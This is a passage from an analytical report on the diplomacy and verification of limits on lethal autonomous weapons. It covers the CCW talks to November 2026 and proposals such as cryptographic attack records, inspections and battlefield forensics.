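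The ban was also narrow, covering only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even if these uses accidentally blind someone. Scharre and Lamberth attribute part of the ban's success to this narrowness, since armies gave up very little. A ban on every weapon that selects its own targets would be closer to a ban on all military lasers. A rule on autonomous weapons as narrow as the laser ban might succeed too, but it would have to allow most of what armies want from autonomy.

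The landmine treaty appeals to campaigners for a different reason, as an example of what can happen when consensus fails. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to write a treaty outside the CCW, and in Ottawa in December 1997, 122 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. A group of states did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The stigma still affected some countries that stayed outside, and the trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped.

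These treaties also suit the campaign's purpose better than the nuclear ones. American and Soviet negotiators mainly wanted to keep their arsenals in balance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five countries a privileged status. The landmine treaty puts the victims first and applies the same rule to every member. It does not need a corps of inspectors, although members must report on destroying their stocks.

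The landmine precedent weakened in 2025 and 2026, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty. All five border Russia and wanted the option of using mines if it invaded. They had been willing to give up mines while a land war seemed unlikely. Similarly, the United States scrapped its nuclear artillery once it no longer expected a Soviet invasion. Both cases suggest that states facing a war will be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons, whichever precedent campaigners choose.

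### The talks in Geneva and the votes in New York

The CCW's parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work the next year. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The group could not agree on what to do next. By 2021 the proposals ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

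Under the CCW's consensus rule, any party can block a proposal by objecting. This keeps the main military powers in the talks, but it lets the least willing of them decide how far the talks go. In November 2023 Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the parties had to hold their whole annual meeting in informal mode, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. They still gave the group of experts a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN, 2025). This allowed the group to draft provisions without settling whether they would form a treaty.

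Supporters of binding rules also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The First Committee is the Assembly's disarmament committee, and the full Assembly votes after it. Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the 2025 one. The resolutions led the UN to collect governments' views and hold consultations in New York in May 2025, but none started treaty negotiations. The Assembly's votes against the neutron bomb in the 1980s did not lead to negotiations either, although the recent majorities are much larger and include most Western governments.

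### What governments wanted in 2026

The American position has been fairly consistent. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument. At the expert group's session in March 2026, American delegates rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute. More than 70 states at that session wanted a binding standard of control. The Americans argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would put armies that obeyed it at a disadvantage against enemies that did not.

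The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states that week to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one", but the final version was weaker. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Brazil complained that the text no longer required weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable, and that the language on prohibitions had become vaguer (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Austria said a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed the United States, Russia and their allies.

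States had nevertheless agreed on more than ever before, including a common description of an autonomous weapon and a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure that its use complies with the law. The American delegation, which had refused to accept "human control" in March, praised these paragraphs in September. The new phrase lists control and judgment separately, so each side can emphasise the one it prefers. The report also included measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

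The same transcript gives governments' views on what should happen next.

| Country | What it wanted after the expert group's report |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiation of a new protocol |
| Brazil | Negotiation of a legally binding protocol |
| Switzerland | Negotiation, with room for both binding and political commitments |
| France | Negotiation, or another mandate if others would not agree to that |
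| Germany | Work towards a "meaningful instrument", legal form not stated |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support, legal form not stated |
| China | A mandate acceptable to all, reached by consensus |
| India | More deliberation, including comparison of national practice |
| United States | Several years of detailed legal and technical work |
| Russia | A continued forum for discussion |

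European states had no common position. Austria wanted a treaty as soon as possible and said another round of discussion would not settle anything. Britain and Germany put more weight on keeping the consensus. France was prepared to negotiate but also listed technical subjects that needed more work, such as how to review a weapon after it is modified.

Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate said that international humanitarian law already applied, that human control was important, and that each state should decide how to exercise it. He also claimed that autonomy could reduce the harm done in war. In practice this was close to the American view, though the United States was more willing to develop the text and suggested longer mandates, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law. These are sensible ways to work out complicated rules,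 but they can also delay a decision.

Singapore put the case for patience most clearly. It called a binding instrument the gold standard, but said that one without the states that have significant capabilities would hardly be effective. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign's organisation, argued instead in a briefing before the September session that states that wanted a treaty should negotiate one even if others stayed away, if necessary at a conference open to countries outside the CCW. The nuclear record supports Singapore on limits that depend on balance, since a cap on missiles would have been pointless without Moscow. The landmine treaty partly supports the campaign, because it affected the behaviour of states that never signed it.

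The ICRC, which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, wants binding rules. It proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those designed to target people. It would restrict the rest by limiting, for example, their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the situations in which armies use them. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by the end of 2026. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain (ICRC 2026) and joined the UN in appealing to states to act.

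### The mandate of 21 November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law was enough. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including these two, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

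The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the group is to recommend one or the other. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) gave a less favourable assessment. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

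The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. From 2024 to 2026 the experts wrote elements that might go into an instrument, and now they are to write the instrument itself. Leaving the legal form open lets the United States and Russia take part in drafting without accepting that the text will bind them. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it, so they would presumably worry less about the open legal form than about whether the text draws a line that soldiers can follow and other states can see.

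The same 128 parties will decide the legal form under the same consensus rule, so a single objection could again block a protocol in 2028. Supporters could then adopt the non-binding version or take the draft outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines. South Africa and Brazil want a negotiated instrument, but South Africa warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW, and Brazil said only that the goal could not be put off indefinitely.

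On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the subject at the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia also have vetoes. In her speech, *No weapon, technology or method of war* (ICRC, 2026), she argued that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

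## Could limits on autonomous weapons be verified? Proposals from 2013 to 2026

The experts who have until 2028 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons will have to decide whether anyone should check that states comply. Nuclear inspectors could expect their findings to stay accurate for a while, because a missile did not change from one day to the next and loading extra warheads onto a large part of a missile force took months. A software update can give a drone the ability to choose its own targets, or remove that ability, without changing anything an inspector can see.

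*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "software update problem". Some weapons would not even need an update. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), written for a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, describes weapons that already find, track and rank their targets and need only a person's approval to attack. Making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a setting.

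### A fleet of 100,000 drones

Armies now use drones in numbers that no nuclear treaty had to deal with. Ukraine and Russia had both fielded more than a million by March 2025, according to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025). It is much less clear how many of them can attack without an operator. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) stated that weapons that search an area for their own targets did not yet exist, except for early models that may have been used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes rapid development and deployment of weapons and command systems that use AI. By September 2026, *The Express Tribune* was reporting that countries were using weapons that could select and attack targets without human input.

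If a country had 100,000 armed drones and a treaty required every one to have a receiver for an operator's commands, inspectors could pick drones at random and open them up. They could use the same kind of calculation as for warheads on missiles to work out how many to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

| Drones without a receiver, out of 100,000 | Drones to inspect |
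|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

Ten inspectors who spent 20 minutes on each drone could check 300 of them in ten hours. The number they need to check hardly depends on the size of the fleet. If 1 per cent of a million drones broke the rule, they would still need to check only about 300. The result would stay useful for some time, because altering a part in thousands of drones takes workshops, spare parts and workers. It would go out of date sooner in a war, when drones are lost and replaced. If a country replaced a tenth of its drones every month, only 53 per cent (0.9⁶) of the original fleet would be left after six months.

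Suppose that the inspectors can also read the software in the 300 drones, and find that every copy requires an operator's approval to attack. They can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of the fleet had forbidden software that day, but the country could still install it later. If installing a new program takes five minutes per drone and 200 technicians work at once, they can convert all 100,000 drones in about 42 hours. Even an inspection of every drone the week before would have given no warning of this.

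Inspectors who read a weapon's software might not be able to tell whether it can attack autonomously, even on the day they read it. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to prove that a program contains no hidden autonomous option, and they expect armies to refuse access to the software anyway. They therefore propose checking the attacks instead of the software.

### Sealed records of each attack

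The treaty proposed by Gubrud and Altmann would require a person to select every target and order every attack, with an exception for supervised defences such as Phalanx. An international organisation would check compliance afterwards, in five steps.

1. The operator's control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Both hold physical keys, without which the weapon does not work.
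2. When the operator orders the attack, a computer takes the part of the record leading up to the order and reduces it to a short code, called a hash or cryptographic fingerprint. A device called a "glass box" stores the fingerprint and the time. Its hardware and software are open for everyone to examine, hence the name.
3. The control station sends the fingerprint and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. That box separately notes when the weapon fires and stores a fingerprint of the weapon's own data.
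4. Inspectors visit from time to time, check that the boxes are working and copy the fingerprints. The full records stay with the state.
5. If someone disputes an attack, the organisation asks the state for the record, computes its fingerprint again and compares the two.

Altmann later added random checks of attacks that nobody had disputed. He expects states to hand over records some months after an attack, when the records are no longer useful to an enemy. He also included drones that blow themselves up, which would send their data back to the control station before impact. The station would then compute and store both fingerprints.

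A fingerprint has the same length whether it comes from a one-line note or an hour of video, and changing a single bit of the file changes the fingerprint. The scheme works only if nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or make a second file with the same fingerprint. Nuclear specialists have suggested similar uses. Philippe, one of the physicists who tested the zero-knowledge method at Princeton, worked with colleagues on a sealed declaration of North Korea's nuclear programme, which the country could open later to show that it had not changed the declaration.

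Suppose a drone destroys a bus on 3 May and inspectors copy the fingerprint on 1 June. In September the state hands over a record in which an operator aims at an armoured truck beside the bus, and the fingerprint matches. The match proves that the record existed in this form by 1 June, so the state did not invent it in September. It does not prove that the record dates from 3 May, because that date depends on the clock in a box that the state held all month. Altmann suggests that the organisation could also download fingerprints over a secure connection. If it did so daily, the state would have a day to forge a record instead of a month.

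Comparing the two boxes provides further evidence. If the weapon's box holds the control station's fingerprint, the weapon and the station were in contact at the time of the attack. The order must also have come before the weapon fired, or it cannot have caused the firing. A record that meets both conditions is consistent with a person having ordered the attack, but Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command.

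### How a state could cheat

The easiest way to cheat would be to build drones without glass boxes. A country could register 100,000 drones and keep another 5,000 in a warehouse for autonomous attacks. Those attacks would leave no fingerprints, and the organisation could ask for a record only after tracing the wreckage to that country. Iraq's secret nuclear programme escaped inspectors in much the same way.

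A state could also forge the record before the computer takes its fingerprint. The drone would choose the target itself, while a second program supplied the operator's commands and a convincing video of hands on the controls. The fingerprint would not expose the forgery, because it reveals only changes made after it is taken. To prevent this, inspectors would have to examine the glass box and the cameras and cables that feed it, but the state would keep all of this equipment between visits. Designers of warhead detectors had the same problem with instruments that the host kept.

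A state would not need to forge records if a real operator approved whatever the computer suggested, but the records would still be of some use. If the operator took 20 seconds over each target, as reported of Israel's Lavender system, the records would show 180 approvals an hour, and other states could judge whether that was human control. Gubrud and Altmann propose a much stricter standard, which few armies that use AI to find targets would meet. Their treaty would require the commander to be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment or on data it has processed, and otherwise to hold fire.

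Jamming would leave gaps even in the records of an army that followed the rules, because a drone that has lost its link cannot send data back before it explodes. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 drone attacks a month and loses contact in 5 per cent of them. It would have 500 incomplete records, and could hide 50 autonomous attacks among them by blaming jamming. This weakness is serious because jamming is also the main reason armies want drones that can finish an attack alone.

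Harack and colleagues think the data might be too large for a device that operates alone for months, but video of each attack would need little storage. If two cameras each record two minutes of video per attack at 5 megabits a second, the record takes up 150 megabytes. A million attacks would fill 150 terabytes, which fits on eight large hard drives.

The 2013 scheme needs more work on secrecy, because the times stored with the fingerprints would show anyone who stole the organisation's database how often an army attacked and when. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the fingerprints. Harack and colleagues describe a remedy in which a state combines many fingerprints into one and submits only the combined one, once a day or once a week. The state can later prove that a particular record was in the batch without having revealed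 how many there were.

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a shorter article by Gubrud and Altmann, argues that the risk of exposure should be enough to deter states from cheating. This is plausible for a government that wants a good reputation and has registered nearly all its weapons, but less so for one that expects to win the war before anyone asks for the records, or that would refuse to hand them over. Altmann writes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. The scheme requires little technology that armies don't already have, since they routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

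### Limits on what inspectors can see

A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be the easiest rule to verify. Inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points under the wings, and would not need to know what the software did. Altmann thinks such a ban would have been the best solution but is now too late. By 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones and about 30 were developing or producing them.

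A treaty could instead limit the number of armed drones above a certain size and treat every one of them as autonomous. The SALT II counting rule for multiple-warhead missiles worked similarly. Inspectors could count large drones at airfields, and states could exchange photographs and weights, as the European treaty on conventional forces required for tanks. Armies would have to accept a limit on remote-controlled drones too. The rule would also not cover most of the drones in Ukraine, which are small enough to store in a shed and easy to make from civilian parts.

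Limits on range and payload also have a loophole. A battery-powered drone that can fly 10 kilometres and return can fly about 20 if it does not come back. An army could halve the drone's declared range by calling it reusable, and an inspector who examined the battery could not tell how the army meant to use it.

Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could show that a drone has too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate autonomously. Kallenborn regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously. But he notes that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves, so a crude autonomous weapon needs very little computing power. A limit low enough to rule out crude autonomy would probably also rule out functions that a remote-controlled drone needs to fly.

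Alternatively, a state could show that the drone's computer has no connection to the trigger, so that only a signal from outside can fire the weapon. That signal could come from another computer instead of a person, but the drone would still depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam, which would limit its ability to operate alone. A software update could not remove this restriction. However, inspectors would have to see much of the design to confirm it, and almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy defeat it.

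The most ambitious idea is to check a drone's software and later confirm that the drone still carries it. The two sides would agree that a program is lawful, load it into the drone in a jointly monitored building and record its digital fingerprint. The drone would encrypt the program with its own key so that an enemy who captured the drone could not copy it. Inspectors could later test the drone, or perhaps its wreckage, to see whether the fingerprint had changed. Harack and colleagues know of no hardware that can do this yet and think it might take several years of concentrated work to build.

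The method would also have to handle frequent software updates. If an army updated 100,000 drones every two weeks, the monitored buildings would have to process 2.6 million updates a year. Banning updates would avoid this, but an army at war changes its software to keep up with enemy jamming and camouflage.

Consumer satellite navigation receivers must already shut down automatically above certain speeds and altitudes, so that nobody can use them to guide long-range missiles. Armies, however, are unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

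### Forbidden targets and observed exercises

A rule could also limit what autonomous weapons attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that a person sets off by being present, coming near or touching them, and those whose target profile represents a person. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The use of other objects can change, so a civilian bus carrying soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it.

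Inspectors could not check compliance with these rules in advance, because the target profile is part of the software. But the rules would make it much simpler to investigate an attack afterward. If a drone hit a bus or a man walking alone across a field, either an operator chose that target or the state broke the rules. The state could produce the operator's record to show that an operator chose it. Without the rules, the state could claim that the drone selected the target itself and that the selection was justified.

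Gubrud and Altmann also have some hope that testing would reveal the development of autonomous weapons. Developers of a powerful system, such as a swarm that attacks warships, would have to test it at full scale and could hardly hide a programme of that size. Altmann proposes that inspectors visit bases and observe exercises. European states already do this under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm Document of 1986.

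Observers might notice, for example, that 200 drones had split into 40 groups, each reacting separately to decoys, with only ten operators present. This would suggest that the drones were acting autonomously. Observers could also ask the host to cut the radio link and see whether the drones still attacked. But if the drones flew home, this would prove only that they did so with the software installed that day, which the host could later replace. Observation would work better for large, complicated systems than for a small drone that has learned to recognise trucks, because the small drone's developers can test it in simulation or in combat, without observers present.

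### Evidence from the battlefield

So many drones are lost in war that investigators have plenty of wreckage to examine. Kallenborn proposes that they recover flight logs, images and video from downed drones and work out how the hardware functions. A drone with no means of receiving commands very probably attacked autonomously. Investigators would have to check for a fibre-optic connection as well as an aerial, because some operators steer their drones through a cable that unwinds in flight.

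The way drones behave in an attack can also be evidence of autonomy. They may react faster than a person could, or so many may adapt to events at once that individual operators could not be directing them. Neither sign is conclusive, because a drone following a target its operator chose also corrects its course within fractions of a second, and a large group may be flying preprogrammed routes.

Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and the enemy, who usually recovers the wreckage, could tamper with it and has a motive to make accusations. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it, so knowing the drone's model was not enough to establish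 what had happened.

Battlefield forensics would be more useful if states also lodged sealed records. An investigator who found an intact glass box in a drone's wreckage could compare its contents with those records. If the drone had no box, the investigator would have evidence of a violation without decoding the drone's software.

### Data centres and the models on a drone

Verification looks more feasible for AI that needs large data centres. Baker, who studied nuclear verification, draws conclusions only about training AI models on thousands of specialised chips. The chips would report how their owners use them, and inspectors would check that nobody had removed or altered the reporting mechanisms.

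For each likely objection, Baker looks for a nuclear treaty that overcame one at least as serious. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other the locations of their missile bases. States might object to the cost, but by his rough calculation inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. They might lack legal authority and experience, but the strict nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors visited intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and the IAEA began with research reactors.

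Baker concludes that AI verification could become about as difficult as nuclear verification was, provided that states prepare for it. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system, set up early, that they could expand quickly once they had the political will. He also warned in 2023 that governments would put up with less for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a fairly low priority, though he thought this might change.

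Harack and colleagues reached a similar result two years later. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year. For weapons that use AI, they rated verification as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years.

Limits on large AI systems would be easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons, largely because of the hardware. Data centres and their power supplies are large and visible, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, and an agreement could require their owners to produce usage logs. Harack and colleagues counted only a few million of the most advanced AI chips in 2025, from a handful of suppliers. Accounting for those chips would not cover the small program on a drone, because a developer can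 train it on ordinary computers.

Checks on large-scale training could nevertheless cover part of military AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and partnerships between arms makers and the companies that build the largest models. Baker gives the example of a rule that large models for autonomous weapons must go through training that makes unintended behaviour less likely. Inspectors might be able to confirm that the training took place, but this would not show how the weapon would behave. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors can measure something physical against an agreed standard, whereas no comparable test detects harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. A developer could also use a large model to train a small one for a drone, and the small one could spread without leaving any trace in the data centre.

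### What the Geneva drafts require

The texts in Geneva have so far relied on states to check themselves. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should test their weapons, train operators and carry out legal reviews, in which a government's lawyers and engineers decide whether a new weapon would break international law. States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. They may exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The draft does not provide for international inspections or require states to declare weapons or show records to anyone else.

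Unlike foreign inspectors, a government's own legal reviewers can see every version of a weapon's software before soldiers install it. The draft asks states to repeat their reviews after any change that significantly affects how a weapon finds or attacks targets, which would include many software updates. But other states have to take the results on trust, and a government that wants a forbidden weapon can approve it. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* found that reviews also require significant technical and financial resources, which gives states a reason to share methods.

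By July 2026 the draft also required weapons to be traceable, according to the ICRC. This was the closest the draft came to the records Gubrud and Altmann had proposed, since tracing an attack requires keeping data about it. The final report in September dropped the requirement, and Brazil complained about the omission. The ICRC did not ask for inspectors in its August paper either.

Altmann finds it striking that verification gets so little attention in this debate when it was so prominent in earlier arms control. An American government commission on AI did consider it and concluded that limits on AI weapons were "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended research to change that. Neglecting verification could matter later, because the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and doubts about verification helped to defeat the nuclear test ban there in 1999. Altmann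 adds that opponents of arms control sometimes use such doubts as a pretext. He suggests that states could begin without a treaty, by voluntarily depositing fingerprints with an intermediary they trust.

### Treaties that work without inspectors

Supporters of a treaty can reply that inspectors are not always necessary. Gubrud and Altmann list bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. None of these bans has a mechanism for checking compliance, yet states regularly respect them. The landmine treaty relies on members' own reports and on an independent monitor run by campaigners.

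In all these cases a violation leaves evidence that others can recognise. A surgeon can find an expanded bullet or a plastic fragment, a doctor can diagnose a laser injury, and investigators can examine the design of a mine left in the ground. An autonomous drone may leave no such evidence. Most of the banned weapons were also of limited military value, so armies had little reason to cheat. Gubrud and Altmann, who also cite these treaties, conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons would need strong compliance measures because it would be easy to break and breaking it may bring an advantage.

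The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme after joining it, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments can develop germ weapons, like autonomous software, in buildings that look civilian from outside. A list of successful treaties without inspectors leaves out cases like this, and may include treaties that have been violated without anyone discovering it.

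Researchers writing for Uppsala University (2026) argue that willing states should nevertheless adopt a treaty on their own, as they did for cluster munitions in Oslo. They say that treaty has damaged the reputations of countries that use the weapons, including some that never joined. However, a country's reputation suffers only if others know what it did. Unexploded bomblets are evidence that cluster munitions were used, whereas critics of an autonomous attack would first have to show that no operator was involved. The researchers also found that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it.

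This difficulty would probably matter less for some rules than for others. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would not depend on proving any individual case, because an army that used such weapons on a large scale would need training, manuals and thousands of soldiers who knew about them. Some of those soldiers would talk or be captured. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws that oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part and to report violations. Such disclosures might expose a widespread practice within months, but they would seldom reveal a few attacks by a special unit.

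How much verification a treaty needs also depends on how much a violation would harm the other side. A country that secretly converted its drones to autonomous operation would gain an advantage, perhaps a large one in the first days of a war. But the other side could convert its own drones almost as quickly if it had the software ready. The threat of a quick response might deter both sides from converting first, even if verification were weak. It would also give both a reason to keep developing the software. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would forbid that development, but inspectors could not reliably detect it.
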